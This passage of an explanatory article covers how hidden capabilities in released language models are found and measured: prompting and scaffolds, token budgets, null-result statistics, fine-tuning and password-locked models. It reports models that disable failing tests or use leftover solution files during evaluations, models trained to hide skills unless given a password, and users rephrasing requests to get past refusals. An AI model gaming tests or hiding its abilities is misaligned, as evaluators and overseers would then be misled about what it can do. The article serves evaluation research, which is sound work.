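# Finding, dating and disclosing latent capabilities in released AI models

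## What a latent capability is and how a released model comes to have one

A latent capability is something an AI model can do that earlier tests and ordinary use did not show. The term applies mostly to large language models, the systems behind products such as ChatGPT. Many latent capabilities are welcome, such as doing school arithmetic better than anyone had measured. Others, such as skill at breaking into computer systems, might have led the developer to release the model differently, or not at all, had it known about them.

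### Weights, prompts and release

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and a fairly short program that uses them to continue a text. Training sets the weights in two stages. In pre-training, which is long and expensive, a computer uses an enormous body of text to adjust the weights so that the model gets better at predicting the next fragment. In post-training, the developer trains the model on a smaller set of examples and ratings so that it follows instructions, holds a conversation and refuses certain requests. The weights then stay fixed until somebody trains them again. A snapshot is one fixed version of the model, identified by a name, a date or a hash (a short code computed from the file).

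A prompt is the text that a user or a program gives the model to continue. A scaffold, which some sources call a "harness", is software around the model that gives it tools, memory, repeated attempts or several cooperating copies. Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a comparatively small amount of data and, unlike a prompt or a scaffold, it changes the model's weights.

A developer can release a model as a hosted service or as open weights. With a hosted model, the developer keeps the weights on its own servers and customers send text to them, often through an API, an interface that lets other programs use the model. The developer can put a filter in front of the model, change the weights without changing the model's name, or withdraw the model. Outsiders see only the text that comes back. Anyone can download, run and modify the weights of an open-weight model. Nobody can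 recall the copies, so a capability discovered a year later is already on an unknown number of machines. But a researcher who kept the file can prove exactly which snapshot she tested.

### Why developers miss things

A language model's skills are by-products of learning to predict text; developers don't program them in one at a time. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022) describes how a model's loss, its average error at predicting text, falls predictably as developers scale up training, while its specific capabilities follow no such forecast. Because the loss averages over text as varied as recipes, court rulings and computer code, it is a poor guide to which particular skill has just appeared. Developers find that out by testing, and they can test only for skills someone has thought of.

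Matuschak's *Emergent capabilities of large foundation models often surprise their creators* quotes a news report of a conference talk by Dario Amodei, formerly OpenAI's vice president of research and later a co-founder of Anthropic. Amodei said that OpenAI had noticed unexpected abilities in GPT-3 during training, including Italian and Python programming, but learned only after release, from a user's tweet, that the model could also make websites in JavaScript. He concluded that you have to "deploy it to a million people" to discover some of what a model can do, and worried that he could build one very good at cyberattacks without noticing. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, Jack Clark, another Anthropic co-founder, wrote that neither OpenAI nor its partners had any idea of the model's full range. He called this a "capability overhang" in a remark that Willison (2023) reposted. Scientific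 American's *How AI Knows Things No One Told It* recounts that the philosopher Raphaël Millière typed a program for the 83rd Fibonacci number into GPT the same month and showed that the model could execute code as well as write it.

These are recollections and remarks, and Clark was talking about a competitor. They show that people close to the work expected to miss things, but finding out how much anyone missed takes measurements.

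New, inexpensive techniques for improving a finished model also keep appearing. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, surveyed techniques such as better prompts, tools and scaffolds and expressed each gain as a multiple of training compute. If a model trained with compute C performs as well with the technique as a model trained with compute C′ does without it, the gain is C′/C. Most of the gains were above 5 and some were above 20, and where a technique needed fine-tuning, that typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own and put little confidence in any single estimate. Still, the low costs mean that many people other than the developer can find or add a capability. Davidson and colleagues suggest a "safety buffer", in which protective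 measures start at a capability level below the one considered dangerous, to leave room for later enhancements.

### What a test score belongs to

A model's score on a test depends on the snapshot, the method, the budget and the date. Changing any of these can change the score a great deal, so a model has no single score.

An experiment on PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion weights, shows the budget's effect. In *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022) tested it on GSM8K, a set of school math word problems. Asked for the answer directly, PaLM got 12.5% right. With a prompt that made it reason first, it got 43.0%. When they drew 40 chains of reasoning per problem and took the most common answer, it got 70.1%.

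Seemingly minor details of how a model is tested can change its score. StrategyQA is a set of yes-or-no questions, so guessing at random should get about half right. Kojima and colleagues tested an OpenAI model called text-davinci-002 on it, and the model scored 12.7% with one closing phrase to draw out the final answer and 54.3% with another. The lower score probably means that the model often answered in a form the scoring didn't accept, because a score so far below chance can hardly measure knowledge.

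The date matters because it determines which techniques people knew, and because the weights behind a hosted model's name can change. Kojima and colleagues compared 16 wordings of their prompt on text-davinci-002. They ran nine of them in April and May 2022 and the other seven, the misleading and irrelevant ones, in August. Their comparison assumes that OpenAI did not change the model between May and August, which is probably true, though nobody outside OpenAI could check.

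Elicitation is the work of getting a model to perform as well as it can on a task, and the elicitation gap is the distance still to go:

elicitation gap = best achievable score − measured score

Both scores refer to the same weights. The measured score is known, but nobody ever observes the best achievable score, which is the highest that any method could reach, because the next method tried might do better. So in practice people report a lower bound on the gap, which is the best score found so far minus the measured one. The definition also needs a limit on the budget, because random guessing would pass any multiple-choice test given unlimited attempts and somebody to pick out the correct one.

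Failing to find a prompt that elicits a capability proves little about whether the model has it. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) reports that two co-authors tried their best to write a prompt that would get a model to reverse a list of five items, and failed. A third co-author wrote one that solved the task perfectly. If only the first two had tried, the paper might have recorded a null result, meaning an evaluation in which the model did not show the capability, even though the model could do the task.

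### Four situations that look alike from outside

Suppose a user shows a released model doing something that its system card does not mention. The system card is the document in which the developer publishes test results at release. There are at least four possible explanations.

The capability may have been present but not elicited, meaning the weights could always produce the behaviour but nobody had used the right method. The standard example is GPT-3 and step-by-step arithmetic, which the next part works through.

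Somebody may instead have added the capability by later training. Toolformer, a model with 6.7 billion weights, was fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. Davidson and colleagues estimate that this took roughly 0.1% of the pre-training compute. The model then beat the 175-billion-weight GPT-3 on several benchmarks. A test of the original snapshot that found no skilled use of these tools would have been correct. But a little fine-tuning can also bring out a skill that the weights already held, so the two cases are hard to tell apart. Researchers study this problem with password-locked models, which they train to hide a skill unless the prompt contains a password.

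A safeguard may block a capability that the model has. Suppose a developer trains a model to refuse questions about writing malicious software, and a user gets a competent answer by rephrasing the question. The user has found a way around the refusal, but the developer may have measured the underlying skill months earlier. Hosted models can also have safeguards outside the weights, such as a classifier that blocks certain requests. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 is a recent model whose safeguards raise the question of whether a capability is absent or only blocked.

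Finally, the developer may have known about a capability and not published it. According to Amodei, OpenAI's staff saw GPT-3 produce Italian and Python during training, so only outsiders were unaware of those abilities until OpenAI disclosed them.

These cases call for different responses. An unelicited capability suggests that the tests were too weak. If a downstream modifier (someone who fine-tunes the model or builds a scaffold for it but is not its developer) trained the capability in, that person should answer most of the questions. A breached safeguard needs repair, and an unpublished result raises the question of who decided not to publish it. The model's behaviour alone cannot distinguish these cases, because a user sees the same output in each.

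### Step-by-step prompting and the wrong GPT-3

In 2022 two groups showed that language models solve far more arithmetic problems if they write out their reasoning before the answer. Wei and colleagues put eight sample problems before the new one, each with a short solution written in sentences. In their illustration, a cafeteria has 23 apples, uses 20 and buys 6 more. The model answered 27 when the examples gave only answers, but when they included reasoning, it subtracted, added and answered 9. Kojima and colleagues found that adding one sentence, "Let's think step by step", produced much of the same improvement with no examples. They let the model write its reasoning, then gave it the question and the reasoning again, with a closing phrase to prompt it for the number.

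The reason this helps is partly understood. A model produces text one fragment at a time, and each fragment depends on everything before it, so the model can use an intermediate result it has written in the next step. Wei and colleagues tested two rival explanations. Having the model print a row of dots before answering, which gave it extra computation but no reasoning, left performance about the same as answering directly. So did placing the reasoning after the answer.

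Wei and colleagues raised text-davinci-002's accuracy on GSM8K from 15.6% to 46.9%. Kojima and colleagues raised the same model's accuracy from 10.4% to 40.7% on GSM8K, and from 17.7% to 78.7% on MultiArith, a set of easier multi-step problems. Text-davinci-002 is not the model that OpenAI released in 2020, so these results alone don't support the common claim that GPT-3 had been able to reason since 2020.

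OpenAI opened its API in June 2020, and the largest GPT-3 model there was called davinci. The forum post *Edit, Insert, and Completions in GPT-3* dates the release of text-davinci-002 to 15 March 2022. *Large Language Models (GPT) Struggle to Answer Multiple-Choice Questions about Code* (2023), citing OpenAI's own index of models, traces text-davinci-002 to code-davinci-002, a model for completing computer code. *A Comprehensive Capability Analysis of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 Series Models* (2023) agrees and places both in the later GPT-3.5 series. However, OpenAI's *Introducing Insert and Edits Capabilities* presented text-davinci-002 as one of the "latest versions of GPT-3", and Wei and colleagues labelled it "GPT-3 175B", adding that it "presumably" matched a model described elsewhere. Their paper first appeared in January 2022, before text-davinci-002 was available, so its figures for that model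 must come from a later revision.

Kojima and colleagues did test davinci as well, in an appendix. These are the percentages of MultiArith problems solved:

| Prompt | davinci ("original GPT-3") | text-davinci-001 | text-davinci-002 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question alone | 3.3 | 8.0 | 17.7 |
| Eight examples, answers only | 8.1 | 14.0 | 33.7 |
| "Let's think step by step" | 19.0 | 47.8 | 78.7 |
| Eight examples with reasoning | 44.3 | 36.8 | 93.0 |

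The retelling is right that the 2020 model, davinci, had an ability that direct questions missed, but it gets the size wrong. Davinci's elicitation gap was at least 41 points (44.3 minus 3.3), while the same subtraction for text-davinci-002 gives about 75. Quoting the second figure for davinci attributes the results of later training to the older model. The clearest evidence about davinci is the rise from 3.3% to 19.0%, because the added sentence contains no arithmetic or sample solutions. The best method also varied between models. The single sentence beat the worked examples on text-davinci-001, but it did not help the smallest GPT-3 model, which has 0.3 billion weights (2.0% before, 1.7% after).

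Kojima and colleagues queried davinci in April and May 2022, and their label for it is correct only if the name still referred to the 2020 weights. That remains an assumption, and nobody can now repeat the test through the API. OpenAI's *GPT-4 API general availability* announced that the older models would be retired on 4 January 2024 and that requests for davinci would from then on go to davinci-002, a new model with different weights.

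### What has changed, and the work that follows

Developers now train models to reason step by step before they answer, an approach that OpenAI's o-series made prominent. The Decoder's *AI progress in 2025 will be "even more dramatic," says Anthropic co-founder* describes such models as using extra computing power to "think out loud". Adding the 2022 sentence to a prompt now mostly requests what the model does anyway, so an evaluator who tries it and sees no improvement has learned very little. Evaluators can now learn more by trying tools, scaffolds, longer runs and light fine-tuning. How long a model reasons has also become part of the budget, and a score is hard to interpret if that setting isn't reported.

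Someone who suspects a latent capability in a released model follows a fairly fixed order of steps. They first search for it using better prompts and tools and larger budgets. If they find something, or if the search fails and the stakes are high, they test the weights by fine-tuning. They then do comparison runs, repeating the test on other models or without some of the help, to learn whether the result came from the model or from what surrounded it. They list the snapshot, method, budget and result in an evaluation record, and fix its date in a way that others can check. Finally, they report the finding to those who can act on it, and the developer does whatever the law requires.

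## Searching a released model with prompts, tools and larger budgets

A search usually begins with a suspicion, such as "this model can probably repair faulty software". That is too vague to test, so the evaluator turns it into a task whose outcome a person or a program can check. The task might be to repair a hundred small programs with one fault each. Every repaired program would have to pass a hidden set of tests, so nobody would need to judge the quality of the attempt.

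### Setting up the task

Public bodies from nine countries and the European Union set out current practice in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a document from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. It tells evaluators to define what they are measuring before they run anything, which stops them from picking the most striking result afterwards. They then divide the tasks into three sets with no items in common: two to five items to explore by hand, a tuning set for trying out prompts and settings, and an evaluation set used only for the final score. As a rule of thumb, 70–80% of the items go in the tuning set and 20–30% in the evaluation set.

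Choosing prompts on one set of programs and scoring them on another matters because, if someone tries forty prompts on the same programs and publishes the best score, that score is partly due to luck. The network ranks this mistake among the most common and most damaging in elicitation. However, splitting the programs leaves fewer for evaluation. With a hundred programs, a 20% evaluation set holds twenty, so each program is worth five points and small improvements can't be distinguished from noise.

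Next, the evaluator measures a baseline by asking the plain question with default settings, running each item several times. The evaluator records the model snapshot, the sampling settings, the reasoning level, and whether safeguards were on, because refusals can lower the score.

An open-weight model's performance also depends on who hosts it. Different companies can run the same weights with a shorter context window, or with lower numerical precision to save money, which makes the model perform worse. A quick check is to run a few items from a benchmark with a published score and investigate any large discrepancy before going further.

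### Adding help one step at a time

From the baseline, the evaluator adds help in order of rising effort. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, published in July 2025 by the British government's AI Security Institute, covers much the same techniques. In practice the order looks like this:

1. Rewrite the prompt. Remove ambiguities, add worked examples, ask for a plan, and raise the reasoning setting if the model has one.
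2. Let the model attempt each task several times, and record how often at least one attempt succeeds.
3. Give it tools, such as a command line or a Python interpreter.
4. Put it in a scaffold that keeps notes, makes it check its work, or has several copies criticise one another.
5. Let it run for longer.

After each change, the evaluator reruns the tuning set and records the change, the reason for it and its effect on the score. Changing one thing at a time shows which change produced a gain, but some changes only work together. For example, a longer run helps little if the scaffold discards the model's earlier notes. The evaluator should therefore retest any change that adds nothing alone, this time combined with the others. The evaluator then runs the best combination on the evaluation set.

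The evaluator has to read the failed runs, not just the scores, to work out what to change next. The most explicit guidance on this is still from METR (2024), a research organisation that measures what AI models can do. METR calls a failure spurious if a small fix would remove it on nearly any task. Examples include a bug that cuts off the instructions, a refusal, or an answer submitted unchecked with most of the budget left. The evaluator fixes these failures even during the final test, or counts the run as a success. METR calls a failure real if it has no obvious fix, such as when the model reasons wrongly about a difficult technical concept. The evaluator tries to remove real failures while practising but lets them stand in the final test.

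Some failures fit neither description. For example, a model may check every step so carefully that it runs out of budget, but telling it to hurry would help on this task and hurt on others. METR lets the evaluator either patch over such trade-offs or fix them in practice and accept any that remain.

METR also recommends ending practice once the spurious failures are gone and the evaluators have either dealt with every major type of failure or dealt with the top five causes and found that new ones still appear. The evaluators then declare that they know of no easy way to improve the result dramatically, and ideally a second team tries to prove them wrong. When METR published this method, it had not yet used it for a full evaluation, and it described its recommendations as "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses only". Sorting the failures seems sensible, but it is an open question whether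 two evaluators would sort the same failures in the same way.

Elicitation can also inflate a score. The international network warns that models sometimes find the answers online, disable a failing test, or use a solution file left in the test environment. Evaluators should therefore read successful runs too, particularly after adding tools. METR lists a practice score far above the final score as a sign of overfitting, and poor results on easy tasks as a sign of weak elicitation. It also suggests running the whole procedure on a model with known abilities, which also tests the evaluator.

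### What repeated attempts and null results can show

Suppose a model succeeds at a task with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. It fails k times in a row with probability (1 − p)^k, so

P(at least one success in k attempts) = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A model with p = 2% will probably fail a single attempt, but it has a 33% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 attempts and a 98% chance in 200. Anyone with a program that recognises success, such as the hidden tests for software repair, can run the attempts automatically and keep one that worked. Without such a program, they can't tell which of the 200 answers is right, so their chance of choosing a correct one is lower than the formula gives.

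The p in the formula must also be the success rate on a single task. If a model succeeds 4% of the time on half of the tasks and never on the other half, its average success rate is 2%. With 200 attempts at each task, it will solve about half of the tasks, but the formula would predict 98% if p were the average.

The same arithmetic run backwards gives the meaning of a null result. If a model fails in all of n runs, the highest p still compatible with that, at 95% confidence, is the one at which n straight failures would happen 5% of the time:

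(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If a model fails all n = 30 independent attempts at a task, the 95% upper confidence bound on its success rate p is about 9.5%. (Dividing 3 by n gives nearly the same answer.) A model with p = 9.5% would have an 86% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 attempts. Thirty failures therefore can't show that the model is unable to do the task, or even rule out that an ordinary user who keeps trying would probably succeed within 20 attempts.

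Getting the upper limit below 1% takes 299 failed runs. More generally, we can combine the two formulas to find how many failed runs an evaluator needs to show that a user who tries k times has less than a 10% chance of success. The answer is about 28 times k, with no successes, or around 570 runs for a user who tries 20 times. Few evaluations of expensive tasks include anywhere near this many runs.

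These limits apply only to the snapshot, prompt, tools and budget tested, so an honest report of a null result would be something like "0 successes in 30 runs, so at most 9.5% at 95% confidence, with this prompt, a command line and 2.5 million tokens per run". Tokens are the fragments of text a model reads and writes, and budgets are usually measured in them.

### How large the budget should be

A run ends when the model finishes, gives up or reaches the evaluator's token limit. Until late 2025 the limit mattered little, because most models got stuck early and extra tokens didn't help. AISI and the security firm Irregular found that this had changed for attacks on computer systems, a field with many checkable tasks. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, from March 2026, there were about 8% of AISI's tasks that the models solved only when the limit rose from 10 million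 to 50 million tokens. Runs at the higher limit cost about $10 on average, and all cost less than $60.

AISI's success rates rose by roughly the same number of percentage points with every doubling of the token budget. Testing with a modest cap can therefore miss a lot of capability, but the number of tokens needed for further gains grows quickly. In AISI's hypothetical example, a model succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million. That is 4.6 doublings at a little over 5 points each, so the next 5 points would take another 50 million tokens per attempt.

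Irregular proposes choosing a budget by cost per success, the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. At $10 a run and a 2% success rate, one success costs $500 on average, which many people could afford. As the budget rises, this cost first falls because more runs succeed, then rises because the extra tokens go to runs that have already gone wrong. AISI recommends finding the budget where the cost per success is lowest. That seems right for estimating what a capability costs to use, but someone looking for latent capabilities should probably use a much larger budget, since the tasks that a model solves only late in a run are the ones earlier tests missed.

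Evaluators can also set the budget according to how long a skilled person would need. AISI's *More compute, more capability* (July 2026) compares human working times with the fewest tokens any model needed for the same task. A one-minute task took thousands of tokens and an hour-long task took millions, and AISI expects a week's work to take billions. One of its simulated computer networks would take a human expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens. A fixed cap therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, which are often the most important for safety.

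The relationship comes only from cyber and software tasks, and results vary widely around the trend. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, every model stopped improving within its usual budget. AISI thinks extra tokens help most where a model can check its own work, such as by running code, and help little where feedback is weak. On its two simulated networks, AISI found gains of up to 59% between 10 million and 100 million tokens and saw no plateau.

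If a model's score is still rising when it reaches the budget cap, the score is a lower bound, and evaluators should report it as one. They can pay for longer runs by saving money elsewhere, for example with optstop, a free tool from AISI that stops testing where the estimate is already precise and continues where it isn't.

### Claude Mythos Preview and the ciphers

When Anthropic launched Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, its first published assessment of the model focused on how well it found software vulnerabilities. Some of the vulnerabilities it found were in cryptographic libraries, but these were mistakes programmers had made in implementing sound methods. On 28 July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported that the same model had found weaknesses in the mathematics itself.

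One result is an attack on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme meant to withstand quantum computers. Experts had reviewed HAWK for two years before this attack, which roughly halves its effective key strength. The other result is a faster attack on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. Researchers regularly study such weakened versions. This one has 7 of the usual 10 rounds, and the model made the best known attack on it between 200 and 800 times faster. Neither result affects any system in use, because HAWK is only a candidate and the AES attack is still far from practical, even against the weakened cipher.

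The AES work is more instructive for anyone running a search because it began with a null result. An Anthropic researcher built a scaffold in which the model could propose and test hypotheses, and asked it to improve on the best published analysis. The first runs ended with the model writing that the task was hopeless and that it had found nothing "because there's nothing easy to find". An evaluator with a fixed script might have stopped there and recorded that the model could not do this kind of research.

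The researcher sent a message that began "the models tend to think it is impossible to solve so they don't try", and added that the models needed a good amount of prompting. In response, the model rewrote the instructions in its own scaffold to call for genuinely new ideas, then produced some that helped against 6 rounds. The researcher asked why it didn't attempt 7.

Over the next three days, the model used several hundred million tokens, and the researcher sent it only three more substantive messages. The researcher asked for new attacks when the model was still trying simple ones, refused when it proposed switching to a different cipher, and then told it again to ignore "low hanging fruit". The central idea came three days after that, and a few more days of refinement brought the total to a billion output tokens.

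METR's 2024 guidelines already covered this. They list two spurious failures that closely match the first AES runs: wrongly declaring a task beyond the model's ability, and giving up with plenty of budget left. An evaluator following the guidelines would have had to fix the problem and rerun the test.

The HAWK attack took about 60 hours, including checking. The researcher had a background in theoretical computer science but was not an expert in this branch of cryptography, and mostly gave advice on project management, such as how the model should keep track of its ideas. The scaffold ran several copies of the model at once. One copy rejected the key idea as infeasible, but another pursued it and got it to work. Running several copies may therefore guard against giving up too early, much as the researcher's messages did in the AES work.

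The HAWK and AES results each cost roughly $100,000 in API fees, about ten thousand times AISI's average of $10 for a 50-million-token run. A standard evaluation in April would therefore have had almost no chance of finding either. Willison (2026), in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, highlighted how much of the human input was encouragement not to give up. This fairly describes the AES work, but the 60-hour figure he attached to it is for HAWK.

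The HAWK attack runs from start to finish on a computer, so anyone can check whether it works. The AES attack needs an impossible quantity of encrypted data, so nobody can run it, and checking it means checking a mathematical argument. Two researchers, neither of them a cryptographer, needed nearly a month to become confident in a result the model had produced in a week. Anyone planning an open-ended search should allow time for this checking. A task with an automatic check takes more work to design, but without one the evaluator may end up with claimed discoveries that nobody has time to read.

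If the model's weights did not change between April and July, this capability was latent rather than created by the scaffold. Anthropic's account mentions no further training in that period. The human messages also suggest that the capability was latent, since they contained no cryptography and the people who wrote them could not have supplied any at this level.

The scaffold gave the model computing tools, let it build on earlier runs, and kept it working for days. In the HAWK work, the model also had access to published research. Without the scaffold, it seems very unlikely that the model would have reached either result in one long answer. A careful description would be that the model could do this research when working in such a scaffold, with someone insisting that it continue.

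Anthropic did not report repeating the work without the encouraging messages or with an older model in the same scaffold, so we don't know how much each part contributed. It is also unclear how often the method fails. After the first two successes, Anthropic tried other ciphers and found some strong results and several minor ones, but it did not report the number of failed attempts. One success per target is not enough to estimate p, the probability that a single attempt succeeds, which the formula for repeated attempts requires.

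### One model, two scores on ARC-AGI-3

Most scaffold effects take fewer resources to demonstrate than that. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games in which a model has to discover the rules and goals by playing. Its score depends on how efficiently it uses its moves compared with people. *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter* (Buntz, 2026) reported that OpenAI's new model GPT-6 Astra received two scores on 3 September 2026, 62.7% and 99.9%. Both came from the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, and they differed mainly because of what the scaffold let the model remember.

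In the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write down. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models. It keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condenses the history when it gets too long. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the score and total cost for each level of reasoning effort (costs rounded to the nearest thousand dollars):

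| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

The two well-known numbers come from different reasoning-effort settings. The gap between the adapter and the Standard harness is 36 points at max effort and 80 at low. Reasoning effort hardly affects the score with the adapter, but changes it by as much as 45 points in the Standard harness. Memory was a larger problem than reasoning, but an evaluator who had tried only the Standard harness would have seen scores rise steadily from low to max effort and might have concluded that reasoning was the bottleneck. The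 adapter runs were also cheaper.

OpenAI had found the same effect five weeks earlier in a model that was already public, GPT-5.6 Sol. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that staff reading the model's attempts noticed that the official scaffold discarded its private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game afresh each time. The scaffold also deleted the oldest moves once the history grew too long. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised the history instead, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, while it used about a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, but its explanation is specific, and ARC Prize's own later results for Astra fit it well.

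ARC Prize publishes both scores because they measure different things. The Standard harness tests every developer's model under the same plain conditions, so the models can be compared. The adapter score shows what Astra can do with the features OpenAI built for it. The adapter score is the relevant one when searching for latent capabilities, since actual users get those features.

Comparing adapter scores with Standard scores can mislead. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* found that a widely repeated comparison set Astra's 99.9%, an adapter score, against Sol's 7.8%, a Standard one, and acknowledged that TNW's own launch coverage had done the same. Strands Agents makes a similar comparison between the 99.95% it says Claude Opus 5 scored with its scaffold and the 30.16% that ARC Prize measured. The 99.95% is a vendor's unverified figure and deserves little weight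 until someone else reproduces it.

### Allowing for gains that come later

A developer about to release a model can test it well with existing techniques, but not with ones that nobody has invented yet. It can still estimate how much new techniques usually add to a model's performance. One unit for this is the compute-equivalent gain, which Davidson and colleagues used to express each technique's effect as the multiple of training compute that would produce the same improvement.

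Davidson and colleagues estimated the gain from LATS, a scaffold that makes a model try several continuations, test them and learn from its mistakes. With LATS, GPT-3.5 beat a simply prompted GPT-4 on HumanEval, a set of programming problems. They estimated that GPT-4 had taken about 10 times as much compute to train as GPT-3.5, so the gain on this benchmark was equivalent to increasing training compute more than tenfold. LATS also used about 80 times as much compute per answer.

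Such a factor converts into time if one knows how quickly developers increase their training compute:

months of scaling = doubling time in months × log₂(compute-equivalent gain)

If the doubling time is six months, a tenfold gain corresponds to about 3.3 doublings, or about 20 months. This conversion is rough. The first GPT-3.5 models appeared in March 2022 and GPT-4 in March 2023, so OpenAI took about one year to make a jump that the formula puts at 20 months.

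The unit is uninformative for tasks where more training compute hardly helps, because the factor becomes enormous without meaning much. One estimate in the 2023 survey was 1.2 million. The unit also fails for tasks that no model can do without a scaffold, such as browsing the web, and evaluators now care most about those tasks. AISI's 2025 elicitation protocol still repeated the survey's range of 5 to 20.

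A newer estimate, based on AISI's work on budgets, uses time horizons instead of training compute. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that it completes 80% of the time. For the leading models on AISI's cyber tasks, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lengthened the horizon from about 2 hours to about 14, a factor of 7, or 2.8 doublings. AISI had earlier found that horizons doubled every 4.7 months, so the larger budget adds as much as about 13 months of progress. But AISI also found that the trend is around 60% steeper when measured with 50 million tokens, and at that pace the same gain equals only about 8 months. A developer that tests with the smaller budget therefore sees roughly what a well-funded user could get from a model 8 to 13 months older.

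A developer can use these figures to decide how large its safety buffer should be. Davidson and colleagues describe how Anthropic did this in 2023. It counted a task as passed if the model succeeded 10% of the time, and a danger threshold as reached if the model passed half of the tasks. A model that succeeds 10% of the time has a 90% chance of succeeding at least once in 22 attempts, so the 10% pass mark is less cautious than it may look.

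Suppose a developer wants stronger protections in place before a model can handle 14-hour cyber tasks, and it tests with 2.5 million tokens. By AISI's numbers, it should act when the measured time horizon reaches 2 hours. Testing with 50 million tokens would be better still, and is affordable. The developer could then save the allowance for improvements it can't yet buy, such as better scaffolds. It should also revise the allowance with each new model, because AISI found that newer models gain more from extra tokens than older ones.

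Little is known about how large the remaining allowance should be. METR (2024) ran preliminary experiments on agents built from GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 to find out how much modest extra effort adds, considering both later work by the developer and work by outsiders with stolen weights. Developers' policies tend to be vague about the allowance. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one framework 25% for its treatment of later enhancements. In that framework, the developer mentions a "safety buffer" and says it may lower its alert threshold if progress is fast, but doesn't explain which enhancements the buffer covers or how its size was calculated.

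The allowance also depends on the type of release. Davidson and colleagues point out that a developer that monitors how customers use a hosted model can use a smaller buffer, because it can restrict access when somebody finds a better technique. The developer of an open-weight model sets the buffer once, before release, and it has to cover every improvement anyone makes for as long as people keep copies.

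## Fine-tuning a model to test what its weights already hold

Prompts, tools and larger budgets don't change a model's weights. If the model still fails, the evaluator can fine-tune it on a few examples of the task and test it again. Fine-tuning requires the weights or a developer that lets customers fine-tune its hosted model, so outsiders can do it most freely with open-weight models.

A better score after fine-tuning can mean that the training brought out a skill the weights already held, which researchers call eliciting, or that it added a new skill, which they call teaching. The difference matters mostly because it affects how much data and expertise someone needs to get the skill. Almost anyone who has the weights can get a skill that five examples bring out, but very few people can get one that takes fifty thousand examples written by experts. The difference also affects who is responsible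 for the capability.

### Why a little training can be enough

*Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) gives a theoretical account of the difference. A model can continue most prompts in several sensible ways. After "What is 2 + 2?" it might write "4", "a simple addition problem" or "2 × 2". One training example that shows the desired kind of answer rules out the others, although it teaches no arithmetic. If a model could be following any of 1,000 equally likely rules and an example fits only one, the example removes about 10 bits of uncertainty (log₂ 1,000).

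Teaching takes more because the training data has to supply every missing piece. Suppose a skill consists of n separate facts and each training example contains one of them, chosen at random. The expected number of examples needed to cover all the facts is

n × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n)

For 100 facts, this comes to about 519 examples. Until then, the model will keep failing on the facts it hasn't seen, however well it has learned the others.

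Donoway and colleagues turn this contrast into a measurement called excess description length, or EDL. Just before training on each example, the evaluator records the model's loss on the correct answer, in bits. (A loss of 2 bits means that the model gave the correct answer a probability of 25%.) Then

EDL = sum of these losses over n training examples − n × final loss on new examples

Two hypothetical models both start with a loss of 2 bits per answer and end at 0.2 bits after 1,000 examples. Model A reaches 0.2 after a single example, so its EDL is 1.8 bits. Model B's loss falls in a straight line, so it averages 0.9 bits above the final value and its EDL is about 900 bits. The models have the same scores before and after training, but model B absorbed 500 times as much information from the data, which suggests that training taught it the task but only elicited an ability model A already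 had.

*Bits That Count*, presented in 2026, applied the measure to several families of models on tasks including arithmetic, reading comprehension and science questions. Elicitation needed orders of magnitude less information than teaching to reach comparable performance. In many cases, a few bits from a single example were enough to achieve much of a model's best performance. Controlled experiments linked the pattern to whether the model already had relevant knowledge.

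EDL depends on the training method as well as on the model, task and data. Evaluators can therefore only compare values that they obtained with the same method.

### Password-locked models

To test whether fine-tuning recovers hidden skills, researchers need a model known to have one. Natural cases are rare, so Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) made their own in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*. They trained models with about 7 billion weights to answer well when the prompt contained a password and otherwise to imitate a much weaker model. They then tried to recover the good answers without the password, and measured their success against each model's performance with it.

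They started with supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce example answers, called demonstrations. The results differed by task:

| Task | Problems in the dataset | Effect of good demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Writing code | 3,837 | One was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance |
| Mathematics (MATH) | 12,500 | One was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance |
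| Explaining faults in code | 3,726 | A few helped a great deal, but the score then stayed below the password score |
| Multiple-choice exam questions (MMLU) | 15,439 | Recovering most of the hidden performance took a few hundred |

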